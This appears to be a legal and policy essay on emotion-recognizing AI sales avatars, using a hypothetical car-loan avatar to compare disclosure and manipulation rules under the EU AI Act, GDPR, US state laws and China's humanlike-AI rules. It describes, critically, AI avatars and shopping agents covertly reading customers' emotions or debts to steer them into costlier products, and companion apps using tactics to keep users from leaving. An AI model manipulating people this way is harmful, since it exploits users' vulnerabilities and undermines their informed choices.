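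The lender must tell customers that an emotion recognition system is operating, but the European Commission confirms that the Act does not require the lender to explain why. The lender also doesn't have to say whether the system processes the information for other purposes. A notice reading "This avatar uses emotion recognition" would probably be enough.

That sentence tells the customer that the system is operating and that emotions are among the things it infers. Article 50(3) does not require disclosure of the specific inferences or how they are used.

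She must receive the notice by the time she is first exposed to the system. The lender can provide it in writing, with a standard icon, aloud or in some combination of these, as long as it is clear, distinguishable from other information and accessible to people with disabilities. One of the Commission's examples is a pop-up notice, shown before a computer game starts, that the game records the player's face and captures emotions. The lender would struggle to defend a sentence deep in its terms as clear and distinguishable.

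A company must inform everyone its system analyses, including children. If the customer's husband sits beside her and the software analyses his face too, the lender must also inform him. The duty also applies to analysis done after the call, so the lender couldn't avoid it by running emotion recognition on recordings overnight.

If the lender notifies the customer at the start of the conversation, she can still decline to talk. But Article 50(3) doesn't require the lender to provide a version without emotion recognition, or to repeat the notice when it offers her a loan.

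National market surveillance authorities enforce these rules. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* also lists the AI Office as an enforcer for systems under its supervision, and the European Data Protection Supervisor for EU institutions. Fines for breaking Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. McCann FitzGerald's *AI Transparency* (2026) notes that older systems got extra time only to mark AI-generated content, not to provide emotion-recognition notices.

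### Bans that a notice can't lift

A company that tells users it is using emotion recognition, as Article 50(3) of the AI Act requires, can still break another part of the Act, data protection law or consumer law.

Since February 2025, the Act has banned using AI to infer emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. EU lawmakers were concerned about the power employers have over workers and schools have over students. They also doubted the science, citing its limited reliability and differences in how people express emotions across cultures and situations. Companies that break this ban, or the bans on manipulation below, risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover.

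The ban depends on whose emotions the software reads. In the European Commission's examples, a call centre may not use voice recognition to track its employees' anger, but the ban doesn't stop it from tracking its customers'. If a loan officer joins a customer's call, the lender could therefore analyse the customer's voice for emotion but not the officer's. The ban also protects job applicants, so a company may not use an avatar to assess candidates' emotions in interviews.

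Whether a tutoring avatar may use emotion recognition depends on the setting. Someone may choose a language-learning app that uses it, but a school may not require its students to use the same app. Emotion recognition is allowed in staff training if the results are not shared with human resources and can't affect anyone's job.

The Commission interprets the medical and safety exceptions narrowly. It limits therapeutic use to certified medical devices, and safety to protecting life and health, which excludes preventing theft. An employer may not monitor its staff for burnout or depression. A clinic that met the medical rules could therefore lawfully use a modern version of Ellie, but an employer that used it to screen its workforce would break the ban.

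Article 5(1)(a) is one of two further bans that apply to manipulation in any setting. Under it, a company may not use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair someone's ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the technique leads the person to make a different decision, and that decision causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

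The European Commission gives an example similar to the car loan, in which an advertiser secretly infers consumers' emotions and offers them higher-priced products when they are most likely to buy. The Commission calls this manipulation, whereas it considers a system that openly analyses customers' emotions to help them to be persuasion. But manipulation is illegal under this ban only if the harm is significant. About $2,500 in extra interest might not meet that test for a customer with savings, but would be more likely to if the customer was in financial difficulty or the lender did the same to thousands of people.

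Article 5(1)(b) bans harmful exploitation of vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Even temporary over-indebtedness can count as such a situation. Loneliness doesn't, because anyone can be lonely, although exploiting it may still break Article 5(1)(a). The lender therefore runs a particular risk if its avatar correctly infers that a customer is deep in debt and uses this to sell her a more expensive loan, because it is then exploiting a vulnerability she really has.

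Disclosure can help a company defend itself against an accusation of manipulation. The European Commission treats awareness and free choice as signs of lawful persuasion, much as Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's account would. But the ban on manipulation also covers influence that people are aware of and can't resist, which Klenk's account explains better. Since people often remain just as persuaded after a warning, regulators shouldn't accept a notice at the start as proof that the customer chose freely.

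Consumer law may be easier to use against the lender. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading and aggressive selling, and an authority only has to show that a practice was likely to change the average consumer's decision, without proving significant harm. A company can break the directive by presenting accurate information misleadingly, so "you pay $112 less each month" could be a problem if the avatar played down the extra interest.

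### What changes in December 2027

The AI Act classifies emotion recognition outside work and education as high-risk, which brings much heavier duties. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, gives the new date for these systems as 2 December 2027.

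Article 50(3) applied on schedule. For 16 months, the notice is therefore the main duty that the Act imposes specifically on lawful emotion recognition.

A provider can sometimes claim an exemption for a system on the high-risk list by arguing that it poses little risk, for example because it does only a narrow procedural task such as sorting documents. The European Commission says systems that profile people never qualify. Profiling means using automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, so an avatar that judges a customer's mood or finances is profiling that customer.

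From December 2027, the avatar's provider will have to manage the avatar's risks, keep technical documentation and tell the lender how accurate the avatar is. The lender will have to assign people to oversee it. If the avatar makes or helps make decisions about customers, the lender will also have to tell those customers that they are subject to a high-risk system. These duties should produce some of the evidence that a truthful content disclosure would need, but the Act doesn't require the lender to pass the accuracy figures on to customers.

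Article 86 of the Act comes closer to use disclosure, because it lets a person ask for an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. A refusal of credit would plausibly qualify, but a seven-year offer that the customer was free to decline would be a weaker case.

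### How Tavus has set up its avatars

Tavus, which supplies avatars to developers, has turned these rules into software settings. Its *EU AI Act Compliance* explains that developers can mark a conversation with an "eu" policy. By default, this policy turns off emotion analysis from the face and voice and turns on a notice that the user is dealing with an AI system. Without the policy, the defaults are reversed.

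| Settings | Emotion analysis from face and voice | Built-in AI notice | Separate emotion-recognition notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defaults, no EU policy | On | Off | None |
| Defaults with EU policy | Off | On | None |
| EU policy, emotion analysis set to "full" | On | On | None |

The built-in banner reads "You are interacting with an AI system" and appears while the avatar speaks a similar sentence before its greeting. That wording addresses Article 50(1), but a customer who saw it wouldn't know that software was reading her face. A lender that chose the third row would have to rewrite the banner or put an emotion-recognition notice somewhere else. Tavus tells developers that they may need to do this and lets them change the text, so a lender can comply, but the lender has to remember to do it.

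The first row is riskier because Tavus doesn't check where the user is when a developer creates a conversation through its programming interface. If the lender forgot to set the EU policy for a customer in Germany and left the other settings unchanged, the avatar would analyse her emotions without telling her that it was doing so or that it was an AI. On another product, Tavus Deployments, the company may set the policy from the visitor's internet address, which would prevent many such mistakes.

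Tavus avatars can also join meetings on Google Meet, Zoom and Teams. The company notes that the organiser may not be in the EU, and that developers can turn on emotion analysis if they conclude that it is appropriate. Developers should be careful with staff meetings, because the European Commission's examples of prohibited uses include software that monitors a work team's emotional tone from the voices and images in video calls.

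By default in the EU, Tavus removes the feature that would require an emotion-recognition notice. This protects customers more than a notice would. But the avatar can still use what the user says and does, and the objects in view. It could infer from what someone said that she was worried about money, which would probably not count as emotion recognition under the Commission's approach to text.

### What people can find out under data protection law

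The GDPR covers all personal data, so it applies whether the avatar drew its conclusion from the customer's voice, her glance or her words. She can learn about that conclusion in two main ways. The lender must give her some information when it collects her data, and she can ask for more later.

| Kind of disclosure | Article 50(3) of the AI Act | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of operation | Yes, by her first exposure | Yes, through information about the purposes of processing |
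| Category disclosure | Only that the system infers emotions or sorts people into categories | Yes, if she asks; less clear in advance |
| Content disclosure | No | Yes, if she asks and the lender still has the conclusion |
| Use disclosure | No | General purposes in advance; a fuller explanation if she asks about certain automated decisions |

Article 13 of the GDPR requires the lender to tell her why it is processing her data, who will receive it and how long it will keep it. This would answer one question that Article 50(3) leaves open, whether a loan officer will see the avatar's conclusions. But companies can describe purposes in broad terms, such as "personalising our service", which wouldn't tell her that the avatar had chosen a longer loan because of her voice. Article 13 also doesn't require the lender to list the categories of data. Article 14 does require this for data from sources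 other than her, but it is unclear which article applies to a conclusion that the lender produced itself.

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, a customer can ask for a copy of her personal data. Whether that includes an avatar's judgement that she is hesitant depends largely on *Nowak* (2017), a case about a trainee accountant in Ireland who failed an exam and asked to see his script. The Court of Justice held that both his answers and the examiner's comments were personal data. Personal data includes opinions and assessments, as long as they relate to the person through their content, purpose or effect. The avatar's judgement easily fits that description, whether or not it is right.

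The right to correct the record is more limited. Nowak couldn't use it to change his wrong answers, because the script accurately recorded what he knew when he sat the exam. The customer can correct "short of money" with a bank statement, but the lender might say that "hesitant" accurately records what its software concluded. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate but has no explicit test of whether an inference was reasonable, so some legal scholars have proposed a right to reasonable inferences.

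The GDPR gives some inferences stronger protection. It bans processing sensitive data, such as data about health or sexual orientation, unless the person explicitly consents or another exception applies. *OT* (2022) concerned a Lithuanian rule under which an ethics commission published officials' declarations of interests online. The declarations could name a spouse or partner, and readers could deduce the official's sexual orientation from that name. The Court held that such data are sensitive even though they reveal the sensitive fact only indirectly.

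If an avatar inferred from a customer's voice that she was depressed, the lender would therefore be processing health data and would almost certainly need her explicit consent. This would be true even if the inference was uncertain. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), the Court held that orders for pharmacy-only medicines were health data even though it was only probable that the customers were buying the medicines for themselves.

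The GDPR's sensitive categories leave out much of what a lender would want to know, such as whether someone is hesitant or short of money. Biometric data are sensitive only when a company processes them to identify someone uniquely, so estimating a person's mood from her face isn't automatically sensitive processing. The lender still needs a legal basis for it, but not necessarily her explicit consent.

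The ruling most useful to the customer is *Dun and Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused someone a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated their credit standing as inadequate. The Court held that the person was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to their data. The explanation had to be concise and understandable, so a complex formula wouldn't be enough. The Court suggested that a company might explain how much the result would have changed with different personal data.

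The lender could work this out by rerunning the conversation without the label "hesitant". Its answer could be both a content and a use disclosure: "We labelled you hesitant. Without that label, you would most likely have been offered five years." The lender couldn't refuse just by calling its method a trade secret. It would have to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which would weigh the lender's interests against the customer's.

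However, the Court was interpreting a right that concerns decisions made solely by automated means and with legal or similarly significant effects. A credit refusal qualifies, but it is less certain that an offer does, because the customer can decline it. In 2018, Europe's data protection authorities advised that most targeted advertising has no such effect. As an exception, they described someone in financial difficulty who regularly sees advertisements for high-interest loans and may take on more debt as a result. The argument would therefore be strongest for a customer whom the avatar had correctly labelled "short of money".

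### Why the answer may come too late

The lender has a month to answer a request for access, and up to two more if the request is complex. EU consumers generally have 14 days to withdraw from a credit agreement. If a customer signs a loan and asks that evening what the avatar concluded about her, the lender could lawfully give her a full answer two weeks after her right to withdraw expires.

She might also get nothing, because access rights apply only to data the lender still holds, and the GDPR doesn't require companies to keep data just to answer possible requests. If the lender's software deleted its conclusions at the end of each call, the lender would have no label to give her, even though the longer loan remained in force. Deletion protects her privacy, but it also removes the evidence of why she got that offer. The lender might also have no label to give her if it used an end-to-end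 model, which may never have produced one.

Directive 2023/2225 on consumer credit, which EU countries must apply from 20 November 2026, addresses part of this problem. It requires lenders to tell consumers when a personalised offer is based on automated processing of their personal data. The car-loan customer would learn this when she received the offer, while she could still ask for another one. This is a partial use disclosure, because she would know that software had shaped the offer but not that a flat "okay" was the reason.

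The 2026 amendments to the AI Act did not change the GDPR's access rights, but a separate proposal that the Commission published in November 2025 would. It would let a company refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person was abusing the right for purposes other than protecting their data. If a borrower requested the avatar's conclusions as evidence in a dispute over her loan, the lender might then argue that she was abusing the right. The proposal would also excuse some companies from giving people information they probably already have, but only if the company's activity isn't data-intensive. A lender that analyses its customers' faces would have difficulty claiming that.

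The same proposal would narrow the definition of personal data, so that information about someone wouldn't count as personal data for a company that couldn't reasonably identify that person. This would make little difference to the lender, which knows its customer's name. It could matter more for the avatar's supplier, which might receive her voice and face without her name and argue that it couldn't identify her.

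## What the United States, China and other countries require

The United States has no federal equivalent of the EU's emotion-recognition notice, and state laws cover different parts of what an avatar does. Illinois regulates face scans, California treats inferences about a person as that person's data, and New York requires companion-chatbot companies to tell users that they aren't talking to a human. China, by contrast, requires companion apps to detect when a user is in distress or becoming dependent on them, so the apps have to make some inferences about users.

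### Face scans and voiceprints

The best-known American law on biometric data is Illinois's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008). It covers retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry. Before a company collects any of these, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, for what specific purpose and for how long, and get a written release. People can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it acted recklessly or intentionally.

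Where the Act applies, a company can't start without the user's agreement, which the EU's notice rule doesn't require. But it is doubtful that the Act applies to an emotion reading that identifies nobody. Software often measures an expression by locating the corners of the eyes and mouth, which seems to be a scan of face geometry. The Act lists such scans as "biometric identifiers" without saying that a company must use them to identify anyone. It does set that condition for "biometric information", meaning data based on such a scan, so a claimant could argue that lawmakers left it out of the definition of identifiers on purpose.

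A company would reply that an identifier must be able to identify people. The concern lawmakers stated in the Act also supports this reading, which is that people can't change compromised biometrics as they can a social security number. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court adopted the company's reading and held that the numerical "face signatures" Facebook made from photographs of people without accounts were outside the Act because they couldn't be used to identify anyone.

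On that reading, whether the Act applies depends on what the measurements could reveal, even if the company uses them only to estimate mood. The Act probably doesn't cover software that records only a downturned mouth, but it may cover software that builds a detailed template of the face. Biometric Update's *Emotion AI excites some businesses, but the legal landscape feels fickle* reports a lawyer's warning that the Act is a risk for companies using emotion AI. The warning is fair, since a company that rents an avatar may not know what the software measures. Biometric liability would be a plausible reason for Nuance Labs to keep Emma from residents of Illinois and Texas.

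The Act's fixed list covers identifiers such as voiceprints and iris scans, but not a pause, a flat voice or a glance at a price. It also omits body movement, although the virtual-reality study described earlier picked individual players out of more than 50,000 by their movements.

Texas's biometric statute has almost the same list and also requires notice and consent, but only the state's attorney general can enforce it. Washington's 2017 statute is narrower, covering only data used to identify a specific individual. It also excludes data generated from photographs, video and audio recordings, which is most of the data an avatar on a website has. Washington's My Health My Data Act (2023) is broader in one respect, because it covers health information that a company infers from other data. An inference that a user is depressed could fall under that law even if the avatar never identified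 her face.

### A right to see the conclusion

The California Consumer Privacy Act gives people a right to know what personal information a business has collected about them. The state's attorney general and a deputy, Bonta and Lee (2022), concluded in *Opinion No. 20-303* that this right covers inferences the business made itself. Courts don't have to follow the opinion, but it is the most detailed American statement of a right to content disclosure.

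The opinion sets two conditions. The business must have drawn the inference from a kind of information listed in the law, and it must have used the inference to create a profile of the consumer. An avatar's inferences from a user's face or voice meet the first condition, because the list includes audio and visual information. The second excludes inferences that a business uses for purposes other than predicting, targeting or affecting what people do. Bonta and Lee give the example of a shop that works out a customer's full postal code to deliver a parcel and then deletes the code.

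An avatar that detects the end of a sentence so that it can reply on time is in much the same position as the shop. An avatar that labels a customer "hesitant" and changes its sales pitch is in a different position, because the law expressly mentions inferences about attitudes, predispositions and "psychological trends", which clearly covers such a label.

The legislator's letter also raised the objection that a business generates inferences itself and so hasn't collected them from anyone. Bonta and Lee reject this because the right covers information collected "about" the consumer, not only information collected from her. The other objection was trade secrecy. Bonta and Lee accept that a company may keep its algorithm secret, but they distinguish the algorithm from what the company concluded about one person. A company that withholds an inference as a trade secret has to prove that it is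 one, and a blanket claim that the information is proprietary isn't enough.

End-to-end models pose a harder problem because they may have no label for the company to disclose. CPPA's *Draft California Privacy Protection Agency Final Statement of Reasons* (2025) notes that, under a change in the law that took effect in January 2025, personal information can exist in an AI system capable of outputting it. This helps a customer whose details a model has retained, but it helps less if the conclusion existed only in the model's activations during a call, because the company then has nothing to search.

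The right can also be slow to use, because a business has 45 days to answer a request and can extend that to 90. Before or at the time of collection, the business only has to state the categories of information it collects and its purposes. Because "inferences" is one of those categories, a notice could be accurate without mentioning that the business infers users' moods or finances.

Quebec has a more useful rule about timing. Since September 2023, its private-sector privacy law has required companies that collect personal information with technology capable of profiling someone to tell that person first and explain how to activate the profiling. Profiling includes assessing a person's economic situation or behaviour. A company that makes a decision entirely by automated means must say so by the time it announces the decision. If the person asks, it must also give the information it used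 and the main factors behind the decision. Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, this duty isn't limited to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, so a personalised loan offer is more likely to be covered.

### Companion laws and the label "AI"

New York's law on AI companions, in force since 5 November 2025, requires a notice that the user isn't communicating with a human, but doesn't require disclosure of what the system infers about the user's emotions. Its definition of an AI companion does mention systems that use "emotional recognition algorithms", which it describes as detecting emotional signals in text, audio or video. Users must get the notice at the start of an interaction, though this opening notice need not be given more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues.

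California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires a notice that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled, and reminders every three hours for users the operator knows to be minors. Neither law requires a company to tell users that it has judged them lonely, or how it acted on that judgement. Both exclude chatbots used only for customer service, so a lender's sales avatar would probably be exempt even from the notice that it is an AI.

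China is preparing identity rules that would cover such avatars. The country's internet regulator published draft rules on "digital humans" in April 2026 and took comments until 6 May, according to Tang's *Digital Human Information Services Regulated* (2026). Huang, a lawyer, writes in a guide for retailers, *数字虚拟人新规解读和对零售行业的主要影响及合规建议*, that shops already use digital humans for marketing, customer service and live-streamed sales. The draft deals with labelling, safety assessments and the rights of people whose likenesses companies use. In July, Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026) still listed the draft as awaiting a decision.

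### Decisions, but not sales pitches

California's newest rules apply to how a company uses what it infers about people. They cover technology that makes a "significant decision" about someone, such as whether to extend a loan, without meaningful human involvement. Businesses must comply from 1 January 2027, according to the CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025).

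From then on, a business will have to give notice before it uses such technology. Francis and Gluck (2025), in *CCPA Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, and Cybersecurity Audits*, explain that the notice must state a specific purpose. It must also give, directly or through a link, the categories of information that affect the output and how the business uses that output. People will be able to opt out unless an exception applies, for example when they can appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. They can also ask afterwards how the system reached its result in their case. These rules come close to use disclosure, and they cover companies that rent software they can't inspect. Francis and Gluck suggest that those companies may need contracts that require their suppliers to explain the software.

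The rules cover the "provision or denial" of a loan. Earlier drafts also covered "access to" services, which might have applied to software that steers people towards one product, but the regulator removed those words. The final rules also expressly exclude advertising. If an avatar both recommends and approves loans, its approval is a significant decision, but its choice of which loan to recommend looks more like advertising. The emotional inference would affect only the recommendation, which the rules leave out.

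Even someone who qualifies may get a vague answer. A business that has used the technology on the same person more than four times in a year can reply with averages, such as which factors affected the results overall. Those averages could easily hide the one occasion when a flat voice changed the result.

California's regulations give emotion inference as an example of profiling that uses "vocal intonation, facial expression, and gesture". Companies must assess the risks before they use people's data to train emotion-recognition software, but they submit the assessment to the authorities on request, not to the people whose data they use. In another example from the regulations, an employer uses software to judge job applicants' voices, expressions and gestures. California will require the employer to give notice of this, while the EU bans employers from inferring applicants' emotions this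 way.

### When a company has to infer

The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules on humanlike AI in December 2025 (*国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知*, 2025). Article 11 said providers must be able to recognise a user's state and must assess users' emotions and dependence on the product. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, described this as an instruction to analyse the user's state of mind while protecting privacy.

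Five government bodies issued the final version on 10 April 2026, and it took effect on 15 July. The full text, translated by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), no longer contains the general instruction to assess emotions but retains several narrower duties.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Emotions | Assess users' emotions and step in if they are extreme | Identify safety risks, and calm users found to have extreme mood swings |
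| Dependence | Assess how dependent users are | Be able to warn of over-dependence, and show a pop-up to users who seem dependent |
| Threat of suicide | A human takes over and contacts a guardian or emergency contact | The provider intervenes and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
| Serious financial loss | Offer comfort and professional help | The provider intervenes and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
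| The user's records | Users can delete them | Users can copy or delete them |

The final text is best read as requiring providers to look for risks, not just to act on those they happen to discover. Providers must identify risks promptly, and the safety assessments they submit to the authorities must cover how they identify users in extreme states. Both duties require drawing conclusions about users, though providers can rely on what users write or say instead of using a camera.

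The rules do not require anyone to tell users what the system concludes about them. If a provider finds that a user is becoming dependent, it must show her a pop-up saying that the content comes from AI, but she may never learn that a judgement about her triggered it. In an emergency, a relative could learn what the system concluded before the user does.

Mistakes could be common. An app with a million users might have 1,000 who are in danger of harming themselves. A detector that catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else would flag 900 people who are in danger and 9,990 who are not. The final rules reduce this problem by requiring contact with a relative about self-harm only when the danger is clear. A user whose family received a false alarm would still have good reason to want to see and correct the conclusion.

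Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, argue that China's rules classify vulnerable users too simply and propose considering their mental condition as well. This could direct help to people whom categories such as "minor" and "elderly" miss, but providers would have to infer more about users to identify them.

Illinois has taken the opposite approach in therapy. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, passed in August 2025, forbids licensed therapists to let AI detect clients' emotions or mental states. A therapist there couldn't use a modern Ellie as its designers intended, while a companion app in Shanghai has to look for signs of distress. But New York's companion law requires reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts that users express, although this mostly means recognising what people have said.

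China's rules also restrict how providers use what they infer about users. Providers may not use psychological manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests, or flatter users so much that they become dependent. When a user asks to leave, the provider must end the session without trying to prolong it. This would prohibit the farewell tactics that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps. The fines are small, however. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts the usual maximum at about $15,000, or $30,000 if someone's life or health is harmed, although the authorities can also order a service to stop.

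### What the car-loan customer could find out

In Illinois, she might learn nothing. The state's biometric law exempts financial institutions subject to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal law on financial privacy, which covers most lenders. The exemption extends to a lender's affiliates but doesn't mention its suppliers. If a separate company provided the avatar and its software scanned the geometry of her face, that company might need her written release. The form would have to state the purpose of the scan, but not that the avatar had found her hesitant.

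California gives people a right to see the inferences businesses draw about them, but Bonta and Lee note that the state's law exempts some banking information that another privacy law already governs. The exemption probably covers what a lender gathers from a loan applicant. It also limits the new rules on automated decisions, which are part of the same law. A customer could therefore demand to see that a furniture shop's avatar had labelled her "hesitant", while a borrower with $2,500 at stake might not be able to demand the same from a lender.

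Federal law does little to fill the gap. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act requires lenders to describe the kinds of information they collect and share, but gives customers no right to see a lender's conclusions about them. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses someone credit on the terms requested must give its reasons or explain how to get them, unless it makes a different offer and the applicant accepts. The car-loan customer hadn't asked for a particular loan length. The avatar proposed five years and then seven, so if she signs, the lender hasn't refused her request and doesn't have to give reasons.

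In China, the rules on humanlike AI probably wouldn't help her either, because they exclude customer service that involves no continuing emotional interaction. That exclusion might not cover an avatar that repeatedly told lonely borrowers it loved talking to them. Otherwise she would have to rely on older laws. The Personal Information Protection Law lets people request a copy of their personal information and an explanation of automated decisions that have a major effect on their rights. If the lender's system counts as a recommendation algorithm, rules from 2022 would also require the lender to let her delete the tags used to target her, which could include "short of money".

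She might not need to see the tag. The same privacy law requires Chinese companies that use automated decisions for marketing to offer customers either an option that isn't based on their personal characteristics or an easy way to refuse. If the lender provided the non-personalised option, she could compare the loan it would show anyone with the one the avatar had chosen for her.

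## The arguments for and against a duty to disclose

None of these laws guarantees that the car-loan customer will learn, before she signs, that the avatar judged her short of money and offered her a longer loan because of it. The argument that the lender ought to tell her anyway has four premises:

1. The avatar reaches conclusions about her that she didn't offer and can't observe.
2. Those conclusions change how it treats her.
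3. People have a claim to know the conclusions that a company uses to influence them.
4. Disclosure serves that claim at an acceptable cost.

The first two premises are factual, and they are true of some avatars but not others, such as one that uses a pause only to time its reply. A company can check what its own product does, but users can't easily do so. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested shopping agents that steered people towards particular products, and the agents influenced far more people than noticed the steering. Most of the disagreement is about whether people have a claim to know and what drawbacks honouring that claim would have.

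### Three grounds for a claim to know

Autonomy is a person's ability to make her own decisions for her own reasons. If the customer believes the avatar showed her a seven-year loan because that is the usual term, she is judging the offer on a false assumption. Telling her might not change her choice, since labels and warnings have done little to weaken persuasion in experiments. But her claim to be told doesn't depend on whether she would change her mind, just as a patient is entitled to hear the risks of an operation even if she would have agreed to it anyway.

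A rough test is whether the avatar could tell customers its reason and still make the sale. Suppose it said, "Your voice went flat, so I'm showing you a loan that costs $2,500 more." If the lender would lose most of its customers by saying this, its sales depend on customers not knowing why they were shown the loan. The test is only rough because an unsettling explanation could also put someone off a good offer.

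Fairness gives the car-loan customer a claim to disclosure even when the avatar is right about her, because bargaining favours whoever reads the other side better. In a buyer-seller exercise described in *Reading your Counterpart*, participants from Singapore who played sellers created more value in the deal, and took a larger share of it, if they were good at recognising posed facial expressions. A seller who notices what a customer cares about can offer her something better, which helps both sides, but reading her can also move money from her to the seller. The car-loan customer can't read the avatar in return, because the lender chose its expressions.

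Users also have an interest in correcting mistaken inferences. In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019) argue that European data protection law gives people control over the data a company collects but very little over how the company evaluates them. They propose a new right covering "high-risk inferences", which are those that invade someone's privacy or damage their reputation, and those that are hard to verify but used for important decisions.

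Before using such inferences at scale, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for them, why the inferences are relevant and acceptable for the purpose, and whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. It would also have to point out counterintuitive links, such as judging someone's creditworthiness from how she clicks. Judging creditworthiness from how she says "okay" would surely count too. Germany applied similar rules to credit scoring from 2010, though that law is no longer in force.

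People could then challenge particular inferences. A company that wrongly recorded that "Jessie is a homeowner" would presumably correct the record once Jessie supplied the facts. But nobody can verify today a prediction that "Jade will default on a loan in the next five years", so Jade could only argue that the data were irrelevant or incomplete and offer more. The company wouldn't have to change its assessment. The car-loan customer would be in the same position if she challenged "hesitant", and could argue only that one flat word is poor evidence.

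The duty to justify inferences in advance may help her more than the right to challenge them. The hypothetical detector described earlier was wrong about 70 percent of the people it flagged. A lender that had to defend it before launch would probably have to improve or drop it, and no customer would need to discover the error herself.

### Whether drawing a conclusion wrongs anyone

Some philosophers think people have a much weaker claim over inferences than this. Mainz (2022) argues in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy* that someone who has obtained information legitimately can draw any inference from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. In one example, Smith tells Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis, and Tom infers that Smith's kidneys don't work properly. Smith didn't know he was revealing this and didn't want Tom to know, but Tom only reasoned from what Smith chose to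 tell him.

Mainz is answering Benedict Rumbold and James Wilson, who hold that people give up privacy only over what they intend to make public. They imagine Annabel, an actress who posts her DNA online to promote medical research, unaware that experts can detect from it a rare disorder she wants to keep secret. On their view, a researcher who works out that she has the disorder and tells the newspapers violates her privacy. They accept that Sherlock Holmes would also infringe it if he met her at a party and set out to deduce her illness from her stories, even if he told no one. Mainz thinks this view leads to absurd duties. For example, a man who knows that owners of a certain pickup truck tend to vote Republican would have to cover his ears when his new neighbour started talking about his own truck.

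Mainz is convincing about Holmes, but the argument gives the lender less protection than it seems to, because it covers only legitimately obtained information. Mainz accepts that Tom might have deceived Smith if he had asked about the dialysis knowing what the answer would reveal, and that Smith didn't realise this and would have objected. An avatar that chats to a customer about her weekend to get a sample of her voice does something similar.

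Mainz also defends only the drawing of inferences, while the claim to know concerns what a company does with them. If Holmes deduces at the party that Annabel is ill and then uses this to sell her an expensive remedy, she has a complaint about the sale, whether or not the deduction violated her privacy. This is a good reason to base the duty to disclose on how a company uses an inference, and to require less of a company that estimates someone's mood and discards the estimate without acting on it.

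### What human salespeople do

Car salespeople routinely read customers' faces without telling them what they see. F&I and Showroom, a trade magazine for car dealers, reports that some researchers advise employers to make the ability to read non-verbal cues a top hiring criterion and to test applicants for it. *Perceiving Emotion in the Buyer–Seller Interchange* (2013) found that salespeople's accuracy in reading emotions affected how well adapting to the customer worked for them. If salespeople have no duty to tell customers what they notice, it seems arbitrary to impose one on an avatar.

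Rosenberg accepts the comparison in *Conversational Agents And the Ethical Risks of Human Manipulation*, but replies that AI is likely to be far more effective. He cites a 2024 experiment in which people who debated GPT-4 had 81.7 percent higher odds of moving towards their opponent's view than people who debated a human. That increase would raise a 50 percent chance to almost 65 percent. But the debates were written, so the experiment tested AI's arguments, not its ability to read faces.

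Rosenberg's chapter on augmented reality gives the more detailed reply, listing seven asymmetries between a person and a conversational agent. Some are much more convincing than others.

| Asymmetry | What Rosenberg expects | Does it set an avatar apart from a salesperson? |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | The agent has a profile of the user, who knows nothing about the agent | Partly. A bank manager may have a file on her too, but the avatar's age, accent and background are invented |
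| Emotional | The agent reads her emotions, while its own are fabricated | Yes, mainly because she can't read it |
| Continuity | The platform learns which tactics work on her, while she may think she is meeting a series of strangers | Yes |
| Information | The agent produces more facts than she can check | Yes, but disclosing inferences wouldn't solve this |
| Strategic | Companies train the agent in sales tactics and psychology | Barely. They train salespeople in these too |
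| Intelligence | The agent out-reasons her | Perhaps, but so do many human advisers |
| Authority | She defers to an agent she thinks is cleverer than she is | Perhaps, and it makes a mistaken disclosure more dangerous |

Rosenberg overstates how well avatars can read users' emotions, but is right that users cannot read an avatar's face as they would a person's. Software may register movements too faint for a person to see, but in the tests on unscripted monologues, both software and human observers were poor at inferring what speakers felt. A customer may learn something when a salesperson who is embarrassed about an interest rate blushes or looks away, but she can learn nothing about the rate from an avatar's face.

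The continuity asymmetry is the most serious, because the lender only needs to record which approach led to a signature. A good salesperson also remembers regular customers, but can't return the following week with a different face and voice and use everything they learned the first time. The strategic asymmetry is the weakest, because Rosenberg's example is DeepNash, which learned to bluff in the board game Stratego, a task quite different from selling car loans.

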